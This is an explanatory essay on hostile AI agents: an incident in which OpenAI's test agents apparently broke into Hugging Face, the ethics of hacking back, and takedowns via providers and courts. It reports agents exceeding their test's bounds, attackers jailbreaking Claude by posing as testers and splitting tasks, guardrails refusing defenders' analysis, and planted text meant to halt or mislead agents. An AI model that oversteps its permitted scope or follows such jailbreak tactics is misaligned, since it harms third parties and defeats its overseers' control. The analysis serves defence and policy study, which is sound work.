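Hugging Face ended the break-in with ordinary measures. It fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their access, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also called in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. These steps did not depend on knowing who the attacker was, and would have worked equally well against a criminal gang. A mistake would mostly have inconvenienced Hugging Face itself.

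They were slow, however. The agents were inside for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day. Faster alerts probably matter more than any form of sabotage, because the agents went from one worker to several clusters in half a day.

After the agents were removed from one network, they went on attacking OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July. Only OpenAI could stop them at the source, and it did so quickly once it understood what was happening. It halted the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. An attack on OpenAI's facilities would have had the same aim, but OpenAI's cooperation achieved it without damage to anyone.

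One of Hugging Face's steps reached beyond its own network. During what the company calls its "counter-intervention", it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container on Modal. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face does not explain how it got them or whether anyone gave permission. If Modal or its customer agreed, this was ordinary cooperation. If Hugging Face went in uninvited through the open service, it entered an outside machine, although only to read and copy files. Its legal position would then depend on whether leaving a service open without a password counts as permission for anyone to use it.

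### Guardrails that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face's staff wanted language models to work through the log of more than 17,000 events, a job that would have taken people days. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the work required sending large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and their guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

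Hugging Face switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. The model decoded the agents' messages and helped rebuild the timeline in hours. Running it in-house also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from reaching another company. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against guardrails on hosted models.

The only refusals Hugging Face reported were of the defenders' requests, while the attacking agents ran with their refusals reduced. This complicates any plan to rely on context bombs. If the agents had copied one into their files, it might have halted only the company's own analysis.

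An investigator and an attacker may submit the same code, so providers can't easily fix this by judging the text alone, but they can check who is asking. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its "trusted access" programme, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models' hacking skills. Such arrangements help only if a company makes them beforehand, so the SANS Internet Storm Center advises defenders to test their AI tools on real malicious files before an emergency and keep a downloaded model as a reserve.

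### Why attribution is hard, and what agents add

Investigators usually start from an internet address, which leads them to a machine or a customer account. They often need records from a provider or the police to learn who was using it. If the machine belongs to another victim, the search starts again from there. Investigators also compare the attacker's code, habits and targets with those of earlier attacks, but some attackers plant evidence to incriminate others.

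The best-documented case is Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that one of its files contained a hidden record of the programming tools supposedly used to build it, which exactly matched a record in malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. But the record did not fit the rest of the file, because someone had copied it there to mislead investigators. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one. A victim who had retaliated based on the first evidence might have attacked North Korea for something Russia did. The same trick can make the wrong criminal group look responsible for an attack.

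A forger could have planted the name of an OpenAI server just as easily. The link the two companies made on 20 July was much stronger because it rested on separate records. OpenAI held credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen, and the storage account appeared in both investigations. Faking this would have required planting matching evidence inside both companies. Attribution usually becomes convincing when independent records agree, but a company under attack does not have time to collect them.

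AI agents make some of the usual clues about an attacker less reliable. Analysts tend to judge an attacker by the best tool they find, because they assume skill is scarce. HiddenLayer points out that this fails here, since the agents produced both properly designed encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials within a single day. Effort is an equally poor guide. The agents repeated themselves, guessed file names they could have looked up, and built the same login routine at least three times. This would be a strange waste of a person's time, but it takes an agent very little effort.

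Even correctly naming the source of an attack may not settle who is responsible. Happe and colleagues argue that responsibility for an agent's attack is spread among the user, the company that makes the model, the developers of the harness and others. Here one company filled most of those roles, so the question was simpler than it will often be. If a small firm had rented the model and run it in someone else's harness, the evidence might have led investigators to any of the three.

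### Agents that attack by accident

OpenAI's agents acted in a hostile way, though OpenAI did not intend them to. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was looking for test answers, and its training had made it extremely persistent. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents were looking for a way round problems that may have been impossible.

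Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the CFAA, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also escaped its author's control. The comparison is only partly apt, because Robert Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, though not to do so much damage, while OpenAI did not mean its agents to enter Hugging Face at all. The CFAA's access offence requires intent, so a prosecutor would have to rely on what OpenAI knew and let happen. Some evidence of this comes from late June, when OpenAI's responders traced suspicious scanning of its research network to an ExploitGym test and decided that they did not need to stop it.

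Fortune reports that Anthropic's models caused a similar incident that came to light the same month. As more companies test agents for hacking ability, defenders should expect to meet some agents whose operators don't know an attack is under way.

The right response depends on whether the operator intended the attack. A criminal will ignore a complaint, but an operator whose agent has escaped has good reason to shut it down and can do so more completely than any outsider. Threatening retaliation cannot deter an operator who does not know about the attack. A message to OpenAI on 12 July, when the agents were still inside Hugging Face, might have ended the attack that day, but only if it reached someone who took it more seriously than OpenAI's responders had taken their own alert two weeks earlier.

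## Whether sabotage counts as self-defence

American and British law forbid hacking victims from breaking into the attacker's machine, but an illegal act can still be morally justified. Philosophers and security researchers have argued since the early 2000s over whether victims who strike back are defending themselves or taking revenge. They mostly had human attackers in mind, so their arguments need some adjusting to fit AI agents.

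### The case for striking back

In *Ethics of Hacking Back*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) sets out a detailed moral case for hacking back but takes no side on whether to allow it. The case starts from the right to defend oneself and one's property, which people keep even where there are police. Someone in a fistfight may hit back even when officers are a minute away, because they could be badly hurt in that time.

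On a view that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, citizens give up the use of force against one another in exchange for the state's protection. Lin argues that if the state fails to protect people from a particular threat, the power to use force against that threat may return to them, while the rest of the agreement remains in force. As a sign of such failure, Lin quotes an FBI official who admitted that the bureau often advised ransomware victims to pay. Lin debates Roff in *Should Washington Allow Companies to Strike Back Against Hackers?*, arguing that companies may be morally justified in striking back even if doing so is illegal.

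The case also relies on the idea that wrongful attackers cannot justly complain when someone stops them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two ways to justify harming a person. In the first, the person is liable, meaning that they have no right against the harm because of what they are doing. They are owed no compensation and may not fight back. In the second, the person keeps their right, but harming them is the lesser evil. The good must be much greater than the harm, and most people think the defender owes compensation. A criminal operator falls under the first justification, but a stranger whose computer the criminal has taken over falls under the second, if either.

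The security researcher David Dittrich traces the demand for private retaliation to victims' frustration with law enforcement (*Debating the Active Response Continuum*, 2013). That frustration explains why victims want to strike back, but does not show that they are entitled to. In an earlier post for the Honeynet Project, a research group that studies attackers, he complains that people rush to simple comparisons with self-defence and leave out rules of engagement, responsibility and accountability (*No, Executing Offensive Actions Against Our Adversaries Really Does Have High Risk*, 2012).

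### Testing sabotage against the conditions

Kenneth Himma (2004), in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, states the usual conditions for defensive force as a "Defense Principle". Such force must be proportional to that of the attack, necessary to repel the attack or prevent harm from it, and aimed at, and likely to harm, only the people responsible. The threat must still exist, because nobody can repel an attack that is over. Himma also requires defenders to have adequate reason to believe that these conditions hold, so a lucky guess is not enough.

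Lin cites John Locke's view that an owner may use force against a thief who is using force, but not against one who is running away. On this view, sabotage counts as self-defence only while the threat is ongoing. Text that misleads or halts an agent almost always meets this condition, since it normally takes effect only while an agent is reading the defender's files. The same is true of a planted command, unless the agent copies the file and another program reads it weeks later. Breaking into an outside server often does not meet the condition, because the attack may be over by the time the defender finds the right server. Hugging Face, for example, did not learn who had attacked it until a week after it had removed the agents.

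Lin asks whether a persistent threat could justify a late response, as it may in war. An operator who has attacked five times will probably attack again. But a strike to prevent the sixth attack relies on a prediction, and a company that has fixed the flaw has less to fear from another attack. A strike meant to make the operator suffer for the first five is punishment, which most people leave to courts.

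**Necessity.** Himma describes an attack that flooded the World Trade Organization's servers with traffic. The company hosting the servers sent the traffic back to the attacking network, although dropping it would have ended the attack. Breaking into a server is likewise unnecessary if cancelling a stolen login would stop the agent. Misleading or halting the agent does so little harm that there is rarely a milder alternative, and the defender can cancel the login as well.

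The necessity condition on self-defence does not require victims to accept every harm that would spare their attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone on a ledge who can escape a murderer either by pushing him off, which would break his leg, or by jumping, which would break their own arm. Most people think the victim may push, although a broken leg is worse, because harm to the person responsible counts for less. By the same reasoning, a company need not shut down its clinics' booking system for a day to spare a criminal's disk, but only if the disk really is the criminal's.

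Poor preparation can also weaken a claim of necessity. If a victim who expects an attack deliberately leaves a stun gun at home, and then has to shoot the attacker, the shooting looks less necessary. Similarly, a large company has a weaker claim that sabotage was necessary if it never arranged a quick way to cancel stolen logins. It is harder to blame a small clinic that could not afford one, and the philosophers who discuss such cases also allow for cost.

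Self-defence must be proportionate, so nobody may kill to prevent a slap. One objection to treating sabotage as self-defence is that hackers usually threaten property, while the familiar examples of self-defence involve threats to life. This objection has limited force, because sabotage normally damages data or machines too. Attacks on computers can also kill. Lin wrote in 2016 that none had done so, but King's College Hospital in London said in 2025 that delays from a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death. A defender who disables the wrong server could cause a death in the same way.

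Planted commands are hard to keep proportionate because their author chooses the harm before knowing what the attack will be. A command that erases a disk has the same effect whether the agent has opened one worthless file or is encrypting a hospital's records. A defender who breaks into a server can at least look around and limit the damage, though this matters little if they should not be there.

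**Harm only to those liable.** Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Some think the person must be to blame for the threat, while others think moral responsibility for it is enough. The standard test case is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and is about to kill a pedestrian. The driver has done nothing blameworthy but knew that driving carries a risk, so some philosophers, such as Jeff McMahan, conclude that the pedestrian may use lethal force against the driver. Others think that taking a small, reasonable risk and having bad luck is not enough to make someone liable to be killed.

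The careful driver is a "minimally responsible threatener", a category in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan, 2016) that includes people who justifiably but mistakenly believe that a risky activity will do no wrongful harm. A penetration tester whose agent strays to the wrong address despite sensible precautions fits this description. OpenAI fits less well because it had reduced its agents' refusals and decided not to act on an earlier alert.

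The disagreement hardly matters for halting an agent, since on either account a tester can be expected to put up with losing a session, but it matters a great deal for a command that erases the tester's laptop. Even if the tester is liable for some harm, the other clients whose reports are on the laptop are not.

### When the machine belongs to a stranger

Lin argues that a defender may not need to know who is guilty, because the threat is what matters in the moment. Police may shoot someone whom criminals have forced to carry a bomb, and a soldier may fire at a sniper without first learning the sniper's name or motives. If Lin is right, a defender might be justified in disabling a hijacked computer even though its owner is innocent.

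But the forced bomber is personally about to kill people. When a server is hijacked, the server poses the threat, and its owner, who may be asleep, is closer to a bystander. Himma, who accepts that hijacked machines look like innocent attackers, also offers a case that fits the owner better. An attacker in an absent neighbour's garden is throwing petrol bombs at a house with a child inside, and the only way to stop the attack is to enter the garden. Nearly everyone agrees that the child's parent may do so without the neighbour's permission.

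Himma derives a "Necessity Principle" from this case. A person may infringe an innocent person's right if doing so is reasonably likely to achieve great moral value, that value significantly outweighs the interest the right protects, there is no other way to achieve it, and the person otherwise respects the owner's rights. The garden case easily meets these conditions. A break-in to save a company's customer records usually does not, because the company can isolate its own machines and does not know what the server is for. A break-in would be easier to defend, under this principle as under the legal plea of necessity, if it were the only way to keep a hospital's ventilators running.

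Himma considers tracing an attack back through other people's machines without damaging them, which is a milder act than sabotage. The Defense Principle cannot justify tracing, because it identifies the attacker without repelling the attack. Under the Necessity Principle, catching a criminal is worth a small trespass, and the police are usually too slow to trace an attack in progress. But tracing must also be reasonably likely to work. Careful attackers route their traffic through several machines, and each extra one lowers the chance of reaching the source, so Himma concludes that private tracing is normally wrong.

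In *Targeting the innocent*, Himma (2004) rejects aggressive countermeasures because victims cannot reliably predict the consequences, and so lack adequate reason to believe that the good will significantly outweigh the harm to innocent people. Himma limited that conclusion to the tools of 2004. The Hugging Face case gives the conclusion mixed support, because logs from the stranger's container helped to reconstruct the attack, but the two companies found the culprit by comparing records. Disabling a server also avoids one of Himma's objections, since it might stop the attack.

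Lin also compares hijacked computers to carriers of an infectious disease, whom health authorities may treat or quarantine against their will. A defender might install a security update on an infected machine, which would benefit its owner. Lin suggests that owners who ignore well-known risks are partly to blame for what happens to them, but concedes that this is in tension with Lin's own complaint that critics of hacking back blame the victim. The customer who carelessly left a container open to the whole internet might fairly lose the use of it for a day, but that reasoning does not apply to the people who relied on the container, because they were not careless.

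Anyone who harms an innocent owner for a greater good should expect to pay for the damage. A reader commenting on Schneier's 2025 post proposed this as a condition of any legal right to strike back, along with an imminent threat, a proportionate response and a protective aim. The payment condition is a useful test of a company's motives, because a company that disables a stranger's server and then keeps quiet has treated the owner as if they had no rights.

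### Vigilantism and feuds

Critics say that private retaliation undermines public authority even when it hits the right target. If every victim may decide who is guilty and how to respond, people lose the protection they gained by giving up force. Lin answers that vigilantes act when a reliable court is available or use more force than they need, whereas hacking victims often have no such court. Lin adds that breaking one law does not bring down the rest, and that striking back might even count as civil disobedience. The last suggestion is weak, because people who practise civil disobedience usually act openly and accept the penalty, while companies that strike back tend to hide it.

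The larger difficulty is that the state's failure to help a victim gives the victim no new rights over bystanders. In Lin's account of Locke, people had a duty to protect others before any state existed, as long as their own survival was not at stake. If the police are slow, a company may no longer be bound by its promise to leave criminals to them. But it still has a duty to the accountants whose server the criminal is using, because that duty never depended on the police.

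Another reader of Schneier's post described using a six-year-old flaw to crash the router of a machine that controlled a network of hijacked computers. The reader could not identify the attacker and expected no help from any police force. The act may well have been proportionate, but the reader admitted that "almost all vigilantes think that about the things they do", and never learned who owned the router or what else it carried.

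In the debate that Baker and colleagues published, Stewart Baker argued that letting companies hire their own defenders would supplement the government's few investigators and spare companies from opening their networks to the government. Hiring professionals would probably reduce mistakes, but it is a separate question whether a victim can pass on the right to use force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, anyone suitably placed may normally stop a liable attacker on a victim's behalf. Some philosophers also think that people may harm an innocent person to save themselves, because they may give their own lives extra weight. A hired security firm could not easily rely on that argument, because it would be protecting someone else's life.

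Lin proposes that judges approve counterattacks, or review them afterwards if there is no time for prior approval. In Stanford CIS's *When Companies Get Hacked, Should They Be Allowed to Hack Back?*, Lin calls it "much too premature" to permit hacking back until such a process exists, with penalties for irresponsible attacks.

Private strikes could also start feuds. Himma imagines a hacker who attacks several large American companies through one another's networks, so that each victim believes a competitor is responsible. If they all strike back, they damage one another instead of the hacker. Himma quotes the analyst John Pescatore, who feared a chain in which Amazon attacks eBay, eBay attacks the tax authority, and so on. Even tracing an attack could damage relations between companies, since a company would not welcome a competitor searching servers that hold its customers' data.

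Lin replies that critics should not blame people for what happens when they defend themselves. If a mugger's victim fights back and the mugger then hurts somebody else, the victim may have helped to cause the injury but is not at fault. This is right when the victim fights the right person with reasonable force. But in Himma's chain, every company after the first hits somebody who did not attack it, and a company that could have foreseen this bears some blame. Whether such exchanges would draw in governments is a separate question that depends on how states have behaved in past disputes.

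### What changes when the target is software

When a defender stops a hostile agent, no person gets hurt. On the usual assumption that an agent has no interests of its own, it has no more right against being stopped than a falling rock does, and the defender need not decide whether it is guilty. Much of the philosophy of self-defence tries to explain how injuring a person can be permissible, and that problem does not arise if the defender disables only the agent's current session. The operator loses some computing time, but cannot reasonably object to that while its agent is breaking in.

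Sabotage with fake documents or forged reports also raises the question of whether defenders may deceive. An intruding agent's operators have little ground to complain about false information in files they had no right to open. Deceiving an honest contractor's agent is different, because somebody depends on its answers. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, warns that European rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves may stop defenders from using them to waste attackers' time. The rules could exempt conversations with intruders, but defenders would then have to be fairly sure who the intruders were.

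Bait is a more doubtful kind of deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses people who insult a rival to get an excuse to hit them. The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan argues that such people lose the right to defend themselves against the punch they expected. Most decoys don't provoke the attack, because the intruder has already chosen to break in. The hidden hints that Mantis can plant come closer to provocation, at least if the defender then seizes the machine of an agent that follows them.

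Automatic responses also raise a problem of responsibility. Happe and colleagues point out that requiring a person to approve an agent's actions helps honest operators avoid accidents but does not restrain malicious ones, who will approve the attack. Defenders are mostly honest operators, so approval would catch the sort of mistake they are likely to make. Planted text removes this check because an agent can read it when nobody on the defender's side is watching.

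The defender therefore cannot satisfy Himma's evidence requirement when the harm occurs, and has to satisfy it in advance by choosing text that would be acceptable whoever read it. Text that ends a session is acceptable for nearly any reader, including a tester who got there by mistake, but a command that erases a disk is acceptable only if the defender can be confident that no tester, employee or hijacked machine will run it. The defender also remains responsible for the result, because they wrote or bought the text to produce it.

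### Traps, stolen goods and guard dogs

Dittrich thinks that comparisons with the physical world almost always fail and that useful ones are very hard to find. Such comparisons still influence people's judgement, so it helps to see where each one fails.

In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages for a thief wounded by a spring-loaded shotgun in an empty farmhouse. Lin draws two objections to booby traps from such cases. Setting a deadly trap puts property above life, and an automatic trap would injure a lost child as readily as a burglar. Lin thinks hacking back differs because it would rarely kill anyone and innocent visitors do not get past a company's defences by accident.

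The second difference has since weakened, because testers' agents break in with permission and OpenAI's agents broke in without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. The comparison also overlooks that a planted command may damage the property of someone who had no part in the break-in, whereas a shotgun rigged to a door injures the person who opens it.

**Recovering stolen goods.** Someone who chases a thief and takes back a bicycle has undone the theft. A data thief takes only a copy, and Lin asks how anyone could steal a secret back, since deleting one copy gives no assurance that there are no others. The bicycle's owner can also see who has it, whereas a company that traces its files to a server may find that the server belongs to another victim.

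A guard dog is a better model than a shotgun for a defensive AI agent, because a dog acts on its own judgement and its owner is responsible for what it does. Britain's Guard Dogs Act 1975 requires a handler to control any guard dog that is free to roam, and it requires a warning notice at each entrance. Defenders could copy both rules. A notice might even help them, since Tracebit found that agents were less likely to reach the worst outcomes after a warning about deception.

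A guard dog stays behind the fence and bites the person in front of it, but a defensive agent can follow a connection into a stranger's network without noticing that it has left its owner's. Once it has deleted a file, it is too late for a handler to call it back. Computerwoche's *Does 'stand your cyberground' stand a chance?* attributes two other comparisons to Lin, bank guards who shoot robbers and merchant ships that fire on pirates. These have the same limit, because guards and sailors can usually see whom they are shooting at.

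### Does speed justify automatic retaliation?

Proponents argue that machine-speed attacks leave no time for careful judgement, so requiring certainty about the attacker would forbid defence altogether. Lin argues more generally that requiring fully certain attribution may be too strict when a victim must react quickly, but does not excuse a victim who makes no attempt to check. Himma also accepts that victims can act sooner than the police and that the best chance of identifying an attacker comes during the attack.

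Speed also multiplies mistakes. If a thousand companies installed a product that automatically attacks whatever machine an intrusion comes from, one operator could use an AI agent to attack them all through the same hijacked server. A person who struck back by mistake would damage that server once, and might notice the error. The product would launch up to a thousand counterattacks on the server's innocent owner before anyone had looked at the first. If the owner also used the product, it would attack back each time, and Pescatore's chain could play out in minutes without anyone having decided to start it.

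The argument from speed supports acting automatically, but it does not show that defenders have to act outside their own networks. The automatic containment that the FBI recommends is just as quick, and its mistakes are easier to correct, because an employee who wrongly loses access can call the help desk, while the owner of a wiped server may never find out whom to contact.

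## Cutting off an agent through its providers and the courts

A victim who isn't allowed to break into an attacker's server can often get someone else to disconnect it. The operator of a hostile agent may depend on a model provider, a cloud host, a domain registry and a network company, and any of them can stop serving the operator. If they don't, a court can order them to. Police with a warrant can also delete malicious software from the computers of people who don't know they have it.

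Most of these methods were developed to fight botnets, which are networks of infected devices under one operator's control. The methods avoid many of the legal and moral problems of hacking back, but they usually take days or months.

### Closing the attacker's accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its own model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

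The operators got Claude to help by posing as security firm employees running authorised tests. Their harness split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a service or trying a password, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. People picked the targets and decided when to start exploiting a flaw, when to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

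Anthropic spent ten days investigating. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The autonomy figure deserves some caution because Anthropic does not explain how it measured tactical work. It also sees only what the group did with Claude, so the total may omit work done by hand or with other tools. It names no victims and gives no internet addresses or files that other defenders could use to check the account. It also had a commercial interest in how readers interpreted the attack, since it argues that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. Still, the logs at times showed several operations per second, faster than any person could type, so software clearly did most of the routine work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, and the operators had to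 check its results.

Anthropic stopped the agents by banning the accounts, without touching anyone's computer. It did not need to know where the harness was running or who owned the machine, which defenders usually don't know. If it had banned an honest tester by mistake, it could have restored the account.

A ban does not undo a break-in, however. In one example Claude created a hidden user account in a victim's database, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams. Such access would remain after the ban until the victim removed it. Ten days is also long enough for an agent that needs at most four hours per attack to attempt sixty, if it works without a break.

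### Operators who don't need an account

Bans have not kept attackers off hosted models. Just Security describes another operation that used Claude, a month-long attack on several Mexican government agencies. It began in December 2025, the month after Anthropic published its findings. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists another Anthropic misuse report, from September 2026, tagged with 37 group labels. Finding and closing abusive accounts now looks like routine work for the company.

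When an operator downloads the model, as the recent ARTEX users did, the provider has no account to close. According to an analysis by the Israeli company Dream, an AI-assisted attack that Taiwan reported in August 2026 used agents in open-source harnesses, which a model provider can't switch off either.

Even these operators need other services. If the harness runs on a rented machine, the cloud host can shut it down, as Modal could have done with the container in the Hugging Face case. The operator also needs a way to reach the target without revealing their own IP address. Many attackers pay residential proxy networks to route their traffic through the internet connections of ordinary households. The victim's logs then show a household's IP address, so a victim who struck back at that address would hit the household.

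### Google's action against IPIDEA

On 28 January 2026, Google announced legal action to remove the domains of IPIDEA, one of the world's largest residential proxy networks (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 2026). Google had counted more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA in one week that month, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (Help Net Security, *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*, 2026).

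Google's court action targeted the domains that controlled the IPIDEA network and the sites that sold it. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* (2026) reports that the network companies Cloudflare, Spur and Lumen helped to coordinate the disruption. Google also set Play Protect, Android's built-in security program, to warn users about apps containing IPIDEA's code and to remove or block them, as it explains in *Here's how we disrupted a massive, malicious proxy network* (2026). Google says it reduced the number of devices available to the operators by millions.

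The police joined a similar action on 2 July, when the FBI and the US tax authority's criminal investigators replaced the homepage of NetNut, another proxy seller, with a seizure notice. They thanked Google, Lumen and others for helping to dismantle hundreds of domains tied to the Popa botnet, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Google had seen 316 clusters of attackers using suspected NetNut connections in one week of June.

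These networks are hard to shut down. Seizing a domain cuts a device off from the operator, but the code stays on the device until somebody removes it. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* argues that the same devices keep carrying traffic for sister brands, and that five of the providers Google named shared one backend operator. IPinfo has a commercial interest, since it sells data for detecting such traffic, but Google also concedes that individual networks appeared resilient after the action against IPIDEA.

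The takedowns also affect businesses that dispute the accusation. Security firms linked NetNut to Alarum Technologies, which denies running a botnet and says users agreed to share their connections. Researchers who tested some of the apps found no clear consent, according to Security Affairs. Alarum may be wrong, but the seizure came before any hearing on its defence.

None of these figures separates AI agents from other attackers. Closing a proxy network hinders everyone who hides behind it, probably including operators of hostile agents, but nobody has shown by how much it hinders them.

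### How a company gets control of a criminal's domain

Microsoft worked out the legal method that Google now uses. Infected computers usually find their operator's server through a domain name. For each ending, such as .com, a company called a registry keeps the master list of which name servers handle lookups for each domain. If the registry changes an entry, every computer that looks up the domain gets its answer from a name server that someone else controls.

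Microsoft therefore sues the operators and asks a judge for a temporary restraining order. The judge decides without hearing the operators ("ex parte"), because they would move to new domains if they knew about the request. The order requires the registry to point the domains at Microsoft's name servers. Infected computers then connect to a "sinkhole", a server that records their addresses and gives them no harmful commands. Microsoft can pass those addresses to internet providers, who can help the owners clean their machines.

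In 2020 Microsoft used an emergency court order to disable the internet addresses of the control servers for Trickbot, a large botnet. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) lists the CFAA, intellectual property law and various torts among the company's claims. According to Raghavan and colleagues, Microsoft used the same strategy in 2025 against RaccoonO365, a service that criminals used to steal Microsoft 365 logins. In these cases the registry changes its own records on a judge's order. Nobody breaks into a computer, so the method avoids the limits on private hacking back.

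### The No-IP seizure

An attempt to cut off malware through its provider went badly wrong in June 2014. Microsoft wanted to stop two related malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, whose operators used a Nevada company called No-IP to keep track of infected computers. No-IP offers dynamic DNS, which gives a permanent name to a device whose internet address keeps changing. Other people use it to reach a home security camera or a small website.

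Microsoft went to court on 19 June and got its order on 26 June, according to Boscovich, a lawyer in the company's Digital Crimes Unit. The order gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Each domain held a great many customers' hostnames, and the malware used only some of them. Microsoft planned to answer every query itself, sending those for malicious hostnames to its sinkhole and passing the rest through.

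On 30 June, the legitimate names stopped working as well. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, Microsoft was after just over 18,000 names, and nearly 5 million innocent ones failed, about 270 for each suspect name. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) says that 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable because Microsoft's misconfigured servers could not answer No-IP's usual billions of queries a day. Microsoft admitted only to "a technical error".

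One of the customers was a student whose mobile game stopped working just after Apple published it. He got bad reviews and nearly lost a course grade. No-IP (2014) reports that another customer lost access to the cameras he used to check on his elderly father. Microsoft returned the domains on 2 and 3 July, but some users were offline for nearly a week, according to Lemos's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (2014).

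The security company Kaspersky found that the seizure disrupted about a quarter of the advanced hacking groups it was monitoring, as Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Seizure Of No-IP Domains Disrupted Criminals & Innocents Alike* reports. But the harm to everyone else was avoidable, and a judge had approved the plan in advance.

The judge had heard only Microsoft's side. The EFF points out that Microsoft told the court it would let through traffic to other names "if there are any such sub-domains at all", when there were millions. No-IP could easily have corrected this if it had known about the case. Microsoft had a good reason to hide the case from the malware's operators, but the EFF sees none for hiding it from No-IP.

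Boscovich replied that security researchers had reported abuse of No-IP's domains many times and that the company had not done enough about it. No-IP says an email to its abuse team would have been enough, and that only a fraction of the 22,000 names Microsoft cited were still active. The settlement on 9 July supports No-IP on the main point, because Microsoft accepted that No-IP was not knowingly involved and said the company took "immediate corrective action" once it saw the evidence.

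The EFF also doubts that the order was lawful in form. Under the federal rules, a temporary restraining order binds the parties, their agents and people acting in concert with them, and the registries that had to move the domains did not fall into any of these groups.

The customers got very little redress. Microsoft expressed regret in its public statement but mentioned no payment to them. Federal rules normally require a company seeking such an order to put up money for anyone it wrongly restrains, but this protects only the parties to the case, and the student and the son with the cameras were not parties. They would have had to sue separately over losses mostly too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

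### Warrants to remove malware

With a warrant, the FBI can access the infected computers themselves, which Microsoft can't do. American judges used to be able to approve searches only in their own district, with few exceptions. The Justice Department complained that a large botnet might require simultaneous warrants in all 94 districts. Since 2016, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge approve a remote search of computers anywhere in the country if criminals have damaged them and they are in five or more districts.

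PlugX shows how such a warrant works. Hackers whom the FBI links to the Chinese government used this program to steal files from computers, and it spread through USB sticks. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, a sworn statement by an FBI agent from December 2024, sets out the plan:

1. PlugX contacts a control server whose address its authors wrote into the program. French police had gained access to that server.
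2. When an infected computer makes contact, the server asks for its internet address, which shows whether the computer is in the United States.
3. If it is, the server sends a "self-delete" command that the hackers had built into PlugX themselves.
4. PlugX deletes its files and the settings that start it with the computer, stops running and erases itself.

The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks under nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025, according to the Justice Department. The FBI had tested the command and found that it left legitimate files alone. The warrants barred agents from collecting the contents of files or changing anything except the malware, and each lasted 14 days before the FBI had to reapply. The judge allowed the FBI to delay telling the owners, because publicity might have led the hackers to alter PlugX. Afterwards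 the FBI posted a public notice and asked internet providers to inform affected customers.

The FBI carried out this sabotage through the attackers' own software, on the victims' machines. A private company that sent the same command would risk committing the CFAA's transmission offence, the same offence the FBI was investigating. The machines' owners did not consent to the FBI's command, but they lost only a program that was spying on them.

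The FBI can sometimes disrupt a botnet without touching most of the victims' machines. Against Cyclops Blink, a Russian military botnet, it disabled the smaller group of devices that passed on commands and left the thousands of others alone. This is safer, but the malware stays on those other devices.

### When the attackers fought back

In September 2024 the FBI disrupted a larger Chinese botnet, which Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded Beijing company, ran for hackers known as Flax Typhoon. The botnet included more than 200,000 infected routers, cameras and other devices. About 126,000 of them were in the United States, according to CyberScoop. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes how the FBI took control of the operators' servers and sent a tested disabling command to the malware on the devices.

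When the operators noticed, they tried to move the botnet to new servers and flooded the systems the FBI was using with junk traffic, in a distributed denial-of-service attack. The FBI withstood the attack and found the new servers "in just a matter of hours", its director, Christopher Wray, said in The Record's *FBI says it recently dismantled a second major China-linked botnet* (2024). Wray thought the operators then realised whom they were fighting, destroyed their new servers and abandoned the botnet.

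That explanation is the FBI's guess, and its opponents may simply have decided that the botnet was lost. Either way, they retaliated while the operation was still going on. Raghavan and colleagues conclude that a private company would face the same response without the FBI's name to protect it. If a clinic software company took over a botnet's servers, attackers could knock its own booking system offline the same day.

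### Speed, accuracy, oversight and redress

The time these operations took varied from days to more than a year.

| Operation | Time taken | Who approved it | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bans (2025) | Ten days of investigation, with bans along the way | Anthropic alone | None known |
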